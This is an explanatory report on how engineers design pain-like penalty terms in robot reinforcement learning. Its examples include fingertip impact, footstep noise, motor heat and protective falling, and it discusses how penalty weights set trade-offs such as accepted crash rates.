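# Built-in pain signals in robot learning and the risks of badly set penalties

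## What is a built-in pain signal in robot learning?

In robot learning, a built-in pain signal is a numerical penalty that an engineer ties to a bodily measurement, such as the force of an impact, the pressure on a fingertip, the noise of a footstep or the heat of a motor. Engineers use such signals in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a robot tries out movements, receives a score for each, and gradually comes to favour those that score well. The signal lowers the score of damaging movements, so training steers the robot away from them, which is part of what pain does for animals.

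In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) trained a Shadow Dexterous Hand to press on a block, first in simulation and then on the physical hand. This five-fingered robot hand has 20 motors that move it by means of tendons. It earned a reward of 1 when any fingertip pressed with more than 5 newtons, about the weight of a half-litre bottle of water. With that reward alone, the simulated hand learned the task quickly but hit the block hard. On a real machine, such blows wear out tendons and break objects. Any limit on motor strength would have to leave room for jobs that need a brief burst of high force, such as hammering a nail. Huang and colleagues instead took reward away whenever a fingertip hit something with high force.

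### Rewards, returns and penalties

Twenty times a second, the hand's sensors measure its joint positions and speeds and the forces on its fingertips. The policy, the learned rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does, then picks the next movement. After each step, the reward function, a rule the designer wrote, gives the robot a number.

Training does not aim at the largest number on any one step. It aims at the largest return, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counted for less. Engineers call this discounting, and they set it with a factor γ between 0 and 1:

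return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives twenty steps later (one second, for this hand) counts for about 82 percent of its full value. Many systems also learn a critic, or value function, which predicts the return from a situation or an action. Training then shifts the policy towards actions with higher predicted returns.

A pain signal enters through the reward function. In its basic form:

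total reward = task reward − (w₁ × c₁ + w₂ × c₂ + …)

Each c is a measurement of something unwanted, such as impact or noise, and each w is a weight that sets how much that measurement counts against the task reward. The product of a weight and its measurement is called a penalty term. If the weight on impact is 0.1, then 10 newtons of impact cancel one unit of task reward.

The hand's penalty is a little more elaborate. Huang and colleagues define impact as the increase in force from one step to the next, so a finger that builds up to 20 newtons over several seconds incurs much less than a finger that gets there at once. They then multiply the impact m by a factor that is close to 0 for light touches and close to 1 for hard blows:

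penalty = m × (1 − a), where a = 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2)))

The quantity a stands for how acceptable an impact of that size is. The penalty is 0.12 for a jump of 1 newton, 1 for a jump of 2 newtons, and 4.99 for a jump of 5 newtons. Huang and colleagues add up the penalties across the fingertips and subtract the total from the task reward without a separate weight. They reason that a designer who cares more about the task can raise the task reward.

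Under this formula, ignoring discounting, a single fingertip that goes from no contact to 5.5 newtons in one step earns 1 for the task and loses about 5.5, for a total of −4.5. A fingertip that reaches the same force in eleven steps of half a newton, which takes about half a second, loses only 0.26 and ends with 0.74. A hand that touches nothing scores 0, so the gentle press scores highest. But a hand that has not yet learned the task will incur penalties well before it finds the reward, and with only these two terms the simulated hand learned to avoid contact altogether.

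### Three uses of a damage sensor

A robot can have a sensor that registers damaging contact without feeding its signal into a reward function. In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) distinguish nociception in robots, which is a description of actual or potential physical damage, from pain in humans, which is by definition an experience. When applied to robots, the words "pain" and "fear" refer to functions of a learning system and don't imply that it feels anything. Whether a negative reward could hurt the system that receives it is a separate, open question. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) argues that even the simple learning programs of that time deserved very small but nonzero moral consideration.

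Engineers have most often used nociception to trigger a programmed reflex. Kuehn and Haddadin (2016) built an elaborate version in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*. Their model skin is two centimetres thick and has three layers filled with simulated nerve cells. An object that presses deeper activates more cells. Each cell either fires a pulse of constant size or does not fire, so the number of pulses indicates how strong the contact is. The model tracks how deep the object goes, how fast it moves, how much stress it causes, and how often contact repeats.

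A controller then compares the stress signal with preset thresholds and sorts the contact into one of four classes. Under "no pain", the arm holds its position and corrects for the push. Under "light pain", it draws back smoothly and returns once the contact ends. Under "moderate pain", it draws back faster and further, and takes longer to return. Under "severe pain", the task ends, the motors only support the arm's own weight and damp its motion, and the arm cannot resume work until a person intervenes.

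Kuehn and Haddadin tried this on a KUKA arm, a lightweight industrial model, fitted with a BioTac fingertip sensor. The BioTac contains no simulated nerve cells, so they fed its pressure reading into the controller in place of the pulses. A person pressed on the sensor with a finger, using varying force, and the arm went through the four reactions. They also added a heat reflex. When the sensor lightly touched a plastic cup of boiling water, the arm retracted by 5 degrees in every joint and waited four seconds before returning. Ackerman reports in *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain* that Kuehn justifies the project by arguing that a robot that protects itself also protects the people who work beside it, since unnoticed damage can lead to accidents.

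The arm learns nothing from this. A counter of recent contacts stiffens it for a while and then fades, but the thresholds and reactions stay as Kuehn and Haddadin set them. If someone puts the hot cup back in the same place every day, the arm will touch it and pull away every day. That may be acceptable in a fixed workplace, but Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues argue that it is not enough in a changing one, where a robot needs to alter its behaviour before contact as well as after it.

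Their own study contains the two remaining uses, both based on the same sensor reading. They trained a simplified two-joint model of the arm of NAO, a small humanoid robot, to bring its hand within 10 millimetres of a target. The harm to avoid was pushing a joint against its mechanical stop. Their nociceptive signal is zero through the middle 80 percent of each joint's range and rises to its maximum at either end.

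In one version of the experiment, the policy and the critic receive this signal as an extra input, with one number per joint that is negative near the lower stop and positive near the upper one. The reward function doesn't use these numbers, so the robot isn't penalized when a joint is near its stop. The policy may or may not learn to use the extra information.

In another version the signal is a penalty. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues scale it, average it over the joints and subtract it from the reward at every step, so that returns fall for any policy that lingers near the stops. (A further version does both, and in their tests the extra input served the arm better than the penalty did.)

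A reflex moves the robot's arm at the moment of contact, whatever the policy was about to do. With a penalty, the reward function records a loss when the finger strikes the block, but the robot's behavior changes only in later attempts, once training has changed the policy. A penalty is therefore poor protection against the first blow, and its effect on later ones depends on what the robot has learned by then. The rest of this report covers penalties used for learning.

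### What the designer fixes and what the robot learns

Engineers describe such penalties as hand-designed and fixed. "Fixed" means that the formula and its numbers stay the same throughout training, though a harder blow still brings a larger penalty. Experience changes the policy and the critic, but not the rule that converts force in newtons into lost reward.

"Hand-designed" means that a person chose the rule. Huang and colleagues write that the acceptability curve would ideally express the probability that an impact damages the robot or its surroundings, which a robot could learn from actual damage. They did not have enough data on damage to estimate that probability, so they made an engineering guess. They picked a smooth S-shaped curve and set both of its parameters to 2, which places the midpoint of acceptability at a jump of 2 newtons.

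Part of the guesswork can be automated. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues wrote the shape of their joint penalty by hand but used an automated search to set its size. The search tried maximum penalties of 0, 0.1 and 1, along with many other settings. The arm with the penalty and no extra input performed best with a maximum penalty of 0.1 and a reward of 10 for reaching the target. The maximum penalty still stayed constant within each training run, which is what "fixed" means here.

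The avoidance that a robot learns from the signal is different from the signal itself, and a psychology experiment illustrates the difference. *Conditioned Emotional Reactions* (Watson and Rayner, 1920) describes an infant, Albert B., who was almost nine months old when an experimenter first struck a steel bar with a hammer behind him. He started violently and cried at the third blow, though nobody had trained him to dislike the noise. A white rat did not frighten him at about that age or at eleven months. Watson and Rayner then struck the bar while the rat was with him, seven times over two sessions a week apart. After that, he cried at the sight of the rat alone and crawled away from it.

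The experiment is weak evidence about children. It had only one subject, and Beck (2009), which sought to identify the child, notes its lack of methodological rigour and questionable ethics. HowStuffWorks' *Why the Little Albert Experiment Could Never Happen Today* mentions a 2021 review that judged the conditioning largely ineffective. There is better evidence for the unlearned response. The review *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* describes a study that measured the startle reflex in infants as young as two months. The experiments in *Repeated elicitation of the acoustic startle reflex leads to sensitisation* also indicate that a startling sound can serve as the unlearned stimulus when a fear of something else is learned. The comparison with robots needs only the distinction between unlearned and learned responses, which doesn't depend on the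 result with Albert.

In a robot the penalty formula plays the part of the steel bar. The part of the rat falls to whatever the sensors happened to report before the penalty arrived. The link between them forms in the critic, and the arithmetic is short. After each step a common learning method computes an error, which Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues write as

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

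where V is the critic's prediction and r is the reward just received. Suppose that the critic starts by predicting 0 everywhere, and that a finger moves towards a block and hits it for a penalty of 5. The error at that step is −5, and the critic lowers its prediction for the situation just before the blow. On the next approach the finger enters that situation from the one before it, and now the error is negative there too, although no penalty has arrived yet. The low prediction spreads backwards in this way, one step at a time. With γ at 0.9, and a policy that keeps on hitting the block, the predictions settle at −5 one step before the blow, −4.5 two steps before it and −4.05 three steps before it.

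Those negative predictions are the learned fear. They link a situation or cue to an expected penalty, which makes the robot avoid it. The critic usually combines them with predictions of task reward, so an engineer sees only the total. Huang and colleagues gave their agent a separate critic for the impact penalty, so an engineer could read off the learned fear for any position of the hand.

A designer can check the penalty formula line by line before the robot moves. The learned fear forms later, during training, in the parameters of a neural network. It depends on both the formula and the situations the robot passed through on the way to a penalty.

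## How do designers turn noise, pressure and heat into penalties?

To write a penalty formula, a designer has to choose which harm to prevent, what to measure, how the penalty should grow with the measurement, where to cut off extreme readings, and how much the result should weigh against the task. Disney's robot Olaf illustrates these choices. It is a walking copy of the snowman from the Frozen films, 89 centimetres tall and about 15 kilograms, and it learns in simulation to reproduce movements that animators made for it. Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, describe one penalty for its noisy footsteps and another for its overheating neck.

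A penalty can target harms other than physical damage. Müller and colleagues wanted quieter footsteps mainly because harsh ones spoil the illusion of a living character, though they also expect softer landings to reduce wear. Overheating in the neck was a more ordinary hazard. The neck's small motors hold up a large, heavy head from inside a slim space under a costume, and they often overheated in early experiments.

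### A proxy for Olaf's footsteps

Physics simulators compute motion and force but not, as a rule, sound. A designer who trains a robot in simulation therefore needs a proxy for noise, a quantity that the simulator does compute and that rises and falls with the noise. Müller and colleagues chose the change in each foot's vertical speed from one simulation step to the next:

noise penalty = min(Δv², Δv_max²), added up over both feet

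Here Δv is the change in speed and Δv_max is a cap. Squaring the change penalises a foot that slams down more than one that slows gradually before it lands. A foot that goes from 0.5 metres per second to zero in a single time step receives a penalty of 0.25. If it loses the same speed in ten equal steps, the total penalty is 10 × 0.05², or 0.025, a tenth as much. Without the square, both landings would receive the same penalty.

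The cap limits the effect of simulator errors. When a simulated foot touches the floor, the physics engine calculates how to keep it from sinking in, which can produce false spikes in speed. A single spike, once squared, could outweigh the rest of the reward and disrupt the critic's training, so Müller and colleagues stop increasing the penalty once Δv reaches Δv_max. However, all landings above the cap receive the same penalty, so training doesn't favor the milder ones. The designer therefore has to set Δv_max above the range of real footsteps and below the range of the simulator's errors.

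In a five-minute run on the real robot, the penalty lowered the mean sound level by 13.5 decibels, which cut the sound pressure to roughly a fifth. The feet still largely followed the animators' movements, but the trained policy smoothed away a small dip in the middle of the original step's swing. The formula penalizes a foot for changing speed in the air just as it does for stopping on the floor, so the penalty also suppressed some silent movements.

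### A limit on how fast the neck may warm

The neck motors report their own temperature, so heat needs no proxy on the real machine. Its difficulty is delay. A penalty that began only at the limit, which Müller and colleagues set at 80 °C, would arrive well after the movements that had built up the heat. They penalize fast warming instead, and they make the permitted rate smaller as the motor gets closer to the limit:

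permitted warming = k × (T_max − T)

heat penalty = max(0, actual warming − permitted warming)

T is the motor's temperature, T_max is the limit and k is a rate constant. If k is 0.1 per second, a motor 10 degrees below its limit may warm by at most 1 degree per second. If it warms by 1.5 degrees per second, the penalty is 0.5. Five degrees below the limit, the permitted rate is 0.5 degrees per second. At the limit it is zero, and beyond the limit the motor has to cool to avoid the penalty. A motor that always warmed at the maximum permitted rate would approach the limit without reaching it. A gap of 10 degrees would shrink to 3.7 degrees after ten seconds and 1.4 after twenty. Control engineers call this kind of condition a control barrier function.

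To apply the formula in simulation, Müller and colleagues had to model how the motors heat up. In their model, a motor warms in proportion to the square of its torque (its turning force) and cools in proportion to how much hotter it is than its surroundings. They fitted the model to 20 minutes of recordings, and on a separate ten-minute recording its predictions were off by 1.87 °C on average.

They also replaced any temperature below 70 °C with 70, and any above 85 °C with 85, in both the penalty and the policy's input. This narrows the range the policy has to learn about and also fixes the rate constant, k. At 85 °C, the formula requires the motor to cool by 5k degrees per second. According to the fitted model, a motor at that temperature that exerts no torque cools by 0.038 × (85 − 43.94), or 1.56 degrees per second. Müller and colleagues chose k so that a motor at rest just meets this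 requirement, which gives 1.56 / 5 = 0.312. With a larger k, a hot motor would incur a penalty even when switched off, and the robot could do nothing to avoid it. This constant has a much firmer basis than the S-shaped curve that Huang and colleagues guessed for their robot hand.

In the test, Olaf looked upward and slowly turned its head from side to side. A policy trained without the heat penalty drove the most vulnerable neck motor to 100 °C within 40 seconds, and Müller and colleagues stopped the trial to save the motor. With the penalty, the policy used less torque long before the motor neared its limit. Close to 80 °C, it began to bring the head towards the horizontal, which took extra torque at first but led to a posture that took less torque to hold. After an hour of the same sequence, the motor averaged 77.3 °C, but the pose was less accurate, with the joints on average 0.14 radians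 (about 8 degrees) away from the positions the animators wanted.

### Heat that builds up over many minutes

The same penalty gave more mixed results on robots whose motors heat up slowly. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, applied it to the Unitree A1, a dog-sized four-legged robot. Carrying a 3-kilogram load, the robot walked for about 7 minutes with a policy trained without the penalty before a knee motor overheated. With a policy trained with the penalty, it walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out. But the second policy kept the robot in cautious postures even when its motors were cool, which made it worse at slopes and stairs.

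Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, attributed this caution to using a single policy for two styles of walking. Their heat penalty grows exponentially as a motor nears its temperature limit, and a single policy trained with it on rough ground ended up standing still. They instead left an ordinary walking policy unchanged and trained a separate policy to correct its output, with a small penalty on the size of the corrections. The corrected robot finished a 650-metre outdoor course in about 13 minutes, whereas the walking policy alone overheated a motor after about 5 minutes.

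Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, think that temperature is the wrong thing to measure. The motors of their robot, the Unitree Go2, another four-legged machine, take tens of minutes to heat up, while a training episode lasts seconds. An extra 10 watts of heat raises a motor's temperature by only about half a degree in 20 seconds. The same gait also heats a cold motor quickly and a hot one hardly at all, so a penalty on the rate of warming depends on the motor's starting temperature as well as on how the robot walks.

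What does respond quickly is the temperature at which the motor would eventually settle if the robot kept walking in the same way. Those extra 10 watts raise it by roughly twenty degrees. Ségas and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. They average each joint's squared torque and speed over about the last second.
2. They enter these averages into a thermal model of the twelve motors and the body, and solve for the temperatures at which heating and cooling balance.
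3. They rescale the results so that 40 °C counts as 0 and 80 °C as 1.
4. They combine the twelve numbers with a formula that stays close to the largest of them.

The last step matters because the Go2 shuts down when any one motor passes about 86 °C. Suppose one motor is heading for 80 °C, which scores 1, and the other eleven are heading for 40 °C, which scores 0. An ordinary average of the scores would be 0.08, which looks harmless. Ségas and colleagues instead raise each score to the 20th power, average the results and take the 20th root, which gives 0.88.

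The model also includes cooling from air flowing past the moving robot. The designers calculated this cooling from the robot's commanded speed rather than its actual speed, so that the policy could not lower its penalty by going faster than instructed.

Trained with the heat penalty, the Go2 carried 5 kilograms at a commanded speed of 1 metre per second for 174 minutes, until its battery ran out, with its hottest motor 14 degrees below the shutdown threshold. Under an older learned policy without the penalty, it shut down after 19 minutes. Each policy was run only once, and the room was 4 degrees cooler for the one that failed, so the comparison if anything understates the gain. The new policy received no temperature readings. It walked upright on straighter legs, while the older one crouched, and it drew 142 watts instead of 244. The heat penalty also led to a higher stance on the A1. Both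 robots, like Olaf with its head, stayed cool largely by changing their posture.

### Estimating the force under each foot

Researchers also disagree about what to measure when penalizing noise. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *QuietWalk* that penalties on foot speed, such as those used for Olaf and for Sony's robot dog aibo, often make a gait less agile and less stable. They instead penalize the force between foot and ground. Their robot, the 29-joint humanoid Unitree G1, has to work without force sensors under its feet because such sensors are fragile and their readings are noisy.

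Hu and colleagues used foot sensors only to gather training data. They put insoles with eight sensing units each under the robot's feet, let it walk, and trained a neural network to estimate the vertical force on each foot from the positions, speeds and accelerations of the joints over the last 0.12 seconds. They trained the network both to match the insole readings and to obey the equation of motion, which attributes to the ground any part of the joints' motion that the motors, gravity and the robot's inertia do not explain.

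This physical condition made the network's estimates much more accurate. Hu and colleagues tested the network on recordings they had kept out of training and scored it with the coefficient of determination, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Without the condition, the network scored 0.39 for the left foot and 0.67 for the right. With it, both scores were 0.99, and the typical error fell from 106 newtons for the left foot and 79 for the right to about 14 for each.

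They then froze the network and used its estimates to compute a penalty while the robot learned to walk in simulation:

impact penalty = α × (F_left² + F_right²)

F is the estimated vertical force on a foot, and α is the weight. The formula has no threshold, so it also penalizes the robot for holding itself up. Some arithmetic of our own invention makes the size of the effect clear, with a robot that weighs 350 newtons, or about 36 kilograms, and α set to 1:

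| Situation | Force on each foot (newtons) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standing on both feet | 175 and 175 | 61,250 |
| Standing on one foot | 350 and 0 | 122,500 |
| Landing hard on one foot | 500 and 0 | 250,000 |

A robot that balances silently on one foot gets twice the penalty of a robot that stands on two, and almost half of the penalty for the hard landing would remain without any impact. Since walking means standing on one foot for part of every stride, the formula favours gaits that keep both feet on the ground for longer, whether or not they are quieter. A penalty on the increase in force, like the one Huang and colleagues used for fingertips, would not have this effect, because the force on a foot bearing a steady load does not increase.

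Hu and colleagues kept the penalty weight α small until the robot walked stably, then raised it gradually to avoid what they call degenerate solutions. Over the same training, they introduced rougher ground and then shoes, including skate shoes, sneakers and high heels.

They compared the result with a standard learned policy at 1.2 metres per second, with the robot's feet bare, on concrete, carpet, wood and a yoga mat. Averaged over the four surfaces, the mean noise level fell from 89.47 to 82.30 decibels, a drop of 7.17, and the peak level fell from 104.28 to 99.30, a drop of 4.98. Only the differences are meaningful, because the microphones sat on the robot's legs, 15 centimetres above the floor, and their absolute readings were unreliable.

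Unitree's stock controller differed from the new policy by 4.17 decibels in mean noise level. The stock controller was apparently the quieter of the two, since Hu and colleagues describe their policy as approaching it and note the stock controller's smoother steps. The new policy's own noise level differed by close to 20 decibels between high heels on wood and sneakers on a yoga mat, so shoes and floors can affect noise more than the training did. Designers also can't tell from a force reading alone how loud a step will be on a given floor.

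### Making fragile parts count for more

A single force penalty for the whole body penalizes a force on the head as much as the same force on the shin. When a humanoid falls, some part of it has to hit the ground, so the designer first has to rank the parts by how much protection they need. Human habits are an unreliable guide to this ranking. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that people protect the head and neck first and the torso second, and may sacrifice their limbs, but they have soft bodies that heal. A rigid metal humanoid absorbs impacts poorly and can't heal.

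Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Crash Course*, based their ranking on the repair history of their own two-legged robot, which is 84 centimetres tall. Most damage had occurred at the head, followed by the shoulders and elbows, so they gave the head a sensitivity of 4, the shoulders 3, the elbows 2, and the pelvis and legs 1. The penalty multiplies the force on each part by its sensitivity and then squares the product:

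fall penalty = (sensitivity × force)², added up over all parts

The formula squares the sensitivity along with the force, so the head, which is 4 times as sensitive as the pelvis, receives 16 times the penalty for an equal blow. A force of 250 newtons on the head brings the same penalty as 1,000 newtons on the pelvis. As with Olaf, the physics engine sometimes produced unrealistically large forces, and Strauch and colleagues capped these at 10,000 newtons during training.

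To test how much the sensitivity values matter, the researchers treated the battery pack on the robot's back as a separate part. They trained one policy with a sensitivity of 1 everywhere and another with a sensitivity of 5 for the battery. In simulated falls with the first policy, the force on the battery exceeded 3,322 newtons in the worst 5 percent of cases. With the second, that figure was 811 newtons, and in most falls nothing touched the battery. There was a tradeoff here too. The robot was also supposed to land in a pose chosen by the user, and its average joint error rose from 0.32 to 0.42 radians. In the physical tests, which used the original ranking, a person repeatedly pushed the robot over with a stick without causing noticeable damage. The tests did not include an unprotected robot for comparison, which is understandable given the robot's price.

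*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranks the parts of the Unitree G1 much more steeply, based on what each part costs to replace and how badly the robot needs it. The head and hands have a weight of 1,000, the shins and shoulders 1, and the torso, thighs and elbows 0.5. Force is not squared, so a newton on the head is penalized 2,000 times as heavily as a newton on the torso. The penalty combines the average over all parts in contact with 0.3 times the largest single value, which discourages both generally rough landings and concentrated blows.

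Meng and colleagues also subtract each part's own weight from the force on it before they apply the penalty. An arm that merely rests on the floor therefore incurs no penalty, but a thigh with the torso on top of it still does. Neighbouring parts of the simulated body overlap slightly where the real ones fit together, which causes the physics engine to produce enormous false forces. A cap would have kept some of this false signal, so the researchers ignore contact between neighbouring parts and penalize excessive loads on the joints instead.

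In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the peak contact force averaged 1,279 newtons, 68.3 percent less than the 4,036 newtons measured when the ordinary walking controller kept running. A fairer comparison is with a robot that switches off its walking controller and uses its motors only to damp its motion. That robot averaged 3,138 newtons, so the reduction was 59 percent. Contacts with protected parts such as the head and hands fell from 56 percent under damping to 0.7 percent.

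On the real G1, Meng and colleagues measured 22.1 percent less impulse, which is force added up over time, than with damping. In simulation, where they measured impulse over a shorter interval, it fell by 18 percent. Both reductions are smaller than those in force, so the penalty seems to have changed where and how abruptly the robot lands more than how much momentum the ground absorbs.

The two rankings differ on elbows. Strauch and colleagues count them among the parts to protect, while Meng and colleagues give them some of the lowest impact penalties, and the trained G1 braces itself on its elbows while flipping its hands out of the way. Both rankings can be right because the numbers describe particular robots. But a designer who used either ranking for another robot could train it to land on its weakest part.

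### Setting the weight against the task

The last number in the formula is the weight. A penalty's influence depends on its weight times the typical values of the measurement, compared with the task reward the robot can get in the same time. Olaf's heat penalty has a weight of 2 and its noise penalty a weight of 0.0025. The heat weight is 800 times larger, but this doesn't show that heat matters more, because it multiplies degrees per second while the noise weight multiplies a squared change in speed.

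Designers try several weights and compare what the robot gains and loses with each. Strauch and colleagues trained policies with different weights on contact force and found, as they expected, that higher weights gave softer falls but less accurate poses. They chose a weight of 200 as a reasonable balance. Some methods leave the balance adjustable after training. For example, QuietPaw, a method for quiet four-legged robots, can change how quiet the robot is to suit its surroundings.

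Ségas and colleagues compared heat-penalty weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They switched the penalty on only after 5,000 rounds of training, when the simulated Go2 could already handle stairs and slopes. With a 5-kilogram load and no heat penalty, the hottest motor was on course to reach 131 °C. An older method, which penalizes squared torque, brought this down to 80 °C at the largest penalty weight that still let the robot learn to walk on every terrain. The heat penalty did no better at 0.1, but it brought the temperature down to 72 °C at 0.2 and 67 °C at 0.3.

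The penalty made the robot follow speed commands less accurately on difficult ground. At 0.2, its speed error on stairs was 18 to 19 percent larger than without the penalty, an increase of 2 or 3 centimetres per second. At 0.3, the errors also grew on rough ground and downhill slopes. Ségas and colleagues chose 0.2 because a motor that settles at 72 °C is already well below its shutdown temperature, and cooling it by another five degrees would have made the robot less accurate.

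## How large should a penalty be?

A penalty weight sets an exchange rate between harm and work, whether or not the designer thought of it that way. If a bump carries a penalty of 5 and a finished job a reward of 1, a robot comes out ahead by giving up four jobs to avoid one bump, but not by giving up six. Huang and colleagues left the weight out of their formula for the robot hand, but the formula still implies an exchange rate, because a jump of 2 newtons in fingertip force cancels the reward of 1 for a press.

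### A choice of three routes

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from across a room, and success pays 1. The short route carries a 10 percent chance of a bump. A detour costs 0.2 in time and energy and carries a 1 percent chance. The robot can also stay put, which pays 0. A bump costs c but doesn't stop the robot from finishing. Without discounting, the expected returns are:

short route = 1 − 0.1c

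detour = 0.8 − 0.01c

staying put = 0

The short route and the detour have the same return when 0.09c = 0.2, or c is about 2.2. The detour's return falls to 0 when c reaches 80.

| Bump penalty c | Short route | Detour | Staying put | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0 | Short route |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | Detour |
| 50 | −4 | 0.3 | 0 | Detour |
| 100 | −9 | −0.2 | 0 | Staying put |

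The designer of this robot can choose from a wide range of penalties, since any value between 2.2 and 80 produces the detour. But that range depends on the room. If the detour only cut the risk from 10 percent to 9, no value of c would make it the best choice. The robot would take the short route up to a penalty of 10 and stay put above that.

The range also depends on the robot's skill. A beginner might bump into something on 60 percent of short trips and 30 percent of detours. Staying put becomes its best option once c passes about 2.7, so a penalty of 5, which makes a skilled robot take the detour, gives a beginner a reason not to move. Something similar happens in real training. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a paper on legged robots, reports that policies trained from scratch tend to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams.

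A designer can also choose a penalty by deciding how often a bump is acceptable. If a trip has no other downside, it is worth making only when the chance of a bump is below 1/c, where c is the penalty. A penalty of 5 therefore allows a bump on up to one trip in five, and a designer who would tolerate only one in 200 needs a penalty of 200. Most people will find it easier to judge a frequency than the size of a penalty.

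### How time changes the price

The relative size of a one-time penalty also depends on how many steps the software runs per second. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces settings for the humanoid robot H1 that give a weight of 1 to following the commanded forward speed and −200 to ending an episode early, typically by falling. The robot receives the tracking reward at every step but the fall penalty only once, so a fall cancels the reward from 200 steps of perfect tracking. That is four seconds of walking at 50 steps a second, or one second at 200 steps a second.

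Some software multiplies every reward term by the length of the time step. The mjlab framework does this by default, according to mujocolab. This keeps the total from a continuous term such as speed tracking roughly constant when an engineer changes the step length. It doesn't do the same for the fall penalty, because it shrinks that penalty and each step's tracking reward by the same factor, so a fall still cancels 200 steps of tracking reward.

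Discounting makes a penalty count less the later it comes. The legged robots in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) received their task reward at the end of an episode and larger penalties for walking than for standing. They learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint to the target.

### When the sign of a reward matters

In a task that never ends, the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary. Adding a constant k to the reward at every step raises the return of every policy by k / (1 − γ), so the best policy remains the best. With k at 1 and γ at 0.99, every return rises by 100.

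This stops being true when an episode can end early. A robot that falls after ten steps collects the constant ten times, while a robot that stays up keeps collecting it. Consider a robot that loses 0.1 per step for ever, perhaps because its motor penalties slightly exceed its task reward. At a discount of 0.99 it faces a return of

−0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = −10

If the robot falls over at once, the episode ends and it stops losing reward. Falling is therefore the best policy unless the penalty for it is more than 10. With a discount of 0.999, the threshold rises to 100, so an engineer who makes the robot give more weight to future rewards can make an adequate fall penalty too small without changing it.

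Adding 0.2 to the reward at every step reverses the result, because staying up now returns 10 and a fall forfeits that. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) keeps its reward always positive so that the robot learns to survive for longer. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, gives a fallen character zero reward for the rest of the episode. This deters falling only if staying up would, on average, have earned more than zero over that time. The same condition applies to constraint methods such as *CaT* (2024), which cut off future reward with a probability that grows with the size of the violation.

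Training code also has to distinguish a fall from a time-out. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reset their simulated four-legged robots after a fall and also after 20 seconds. After a time-out, they add the critic's prediction of the rewards that would have followed, but after a fall they add nothing. Without this distinction, the critic would learn from time-outs that rewards and penalties can stop for no reason the robot can sense.

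Code for legged robots often includes a safeguard that clips negative reward totals at zero. The code in LeggedGym-Ex's *custom rewards* adds up the weighted terms for each step and replaces a negative sum with 0. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* turns this option on by default. No step can then score below zero, so a robot never gains by ending the episode.

Clipping each step's reward at zero is a particular problem for pain signals because it can erase the difference between large and very large penalties. Suppose a robot earns 0.8 for the task on some step. A contact penalty of 0.5 reduces its reward to 0.3, but penalties of 2 and 20 both reduce it to 0. However large the designer makes the penalty weight, a blow can't take away more than the task reward for that step unless it also knocks the robot over or spoils later steps.

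Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, tested a penalty with this kind of ceiling. They trained a simulated KUKA arm to move its joints as fast as possible and set the reward to zero on any step that broke a position or speed limit. Of 1,000 five-second movements, 52.7 percent broke a limit at least once. In another version, the reward shrank gradually once a joint passed half of its permitted position or speed. The share of movements that broke a limit fell to 8.0 percent, but the average speed also fell, from 71 to 51 percent of the speed limit.

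### The crash rates that published rewards accept

Self-driving cars are a good test of whether designers choose penalties they would defend, because most people have some idea of what crash rate is acceptable. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, largely through correspondence with the researchers. Nine of the ten gave enough detail to calculate the undiscounted return when the car reaches its destination, when it drives well but crashes halfway, and when it stays parked.

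Presumably everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than the parked car, because the reward for progress before the crash was larger than the penalty for crashing.

For a finer test, Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk a reward function accepts. They looked for the share of successful trips, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same return:

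return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

In an invented example, a reward function gives a car 0 for staying parked, 10 for a successful trip and −90 for a crash. Driving and parking have the same expected reward when the probability of success is 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. If the route is one kilometre long and the crash happens halfway, the car covers 9.5 kilometres over those ten trips. Driving therefore has a higher expected reward than parking for any car that crashes less than once every 9.5 kilometres.

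Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States. For a very low standard, they took drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash more often per kilometre than any other age group, and multiplied their risk by 37 to represent drunkenness. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. The strictest would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

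These figures show which behavior the reward functions favor, not how the trained cars drove, and a designer may have had a reason to set a low collision penalty. If the penalty is very large, a learner that still drives badly may correctly learn that not driving earns more reward, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but propose starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Hu and colleagues did something similar with the noise penalty on their humanoid. Raising the penalty gradually lets the learner improve, but the designer still has to know how large the final penalty should be.

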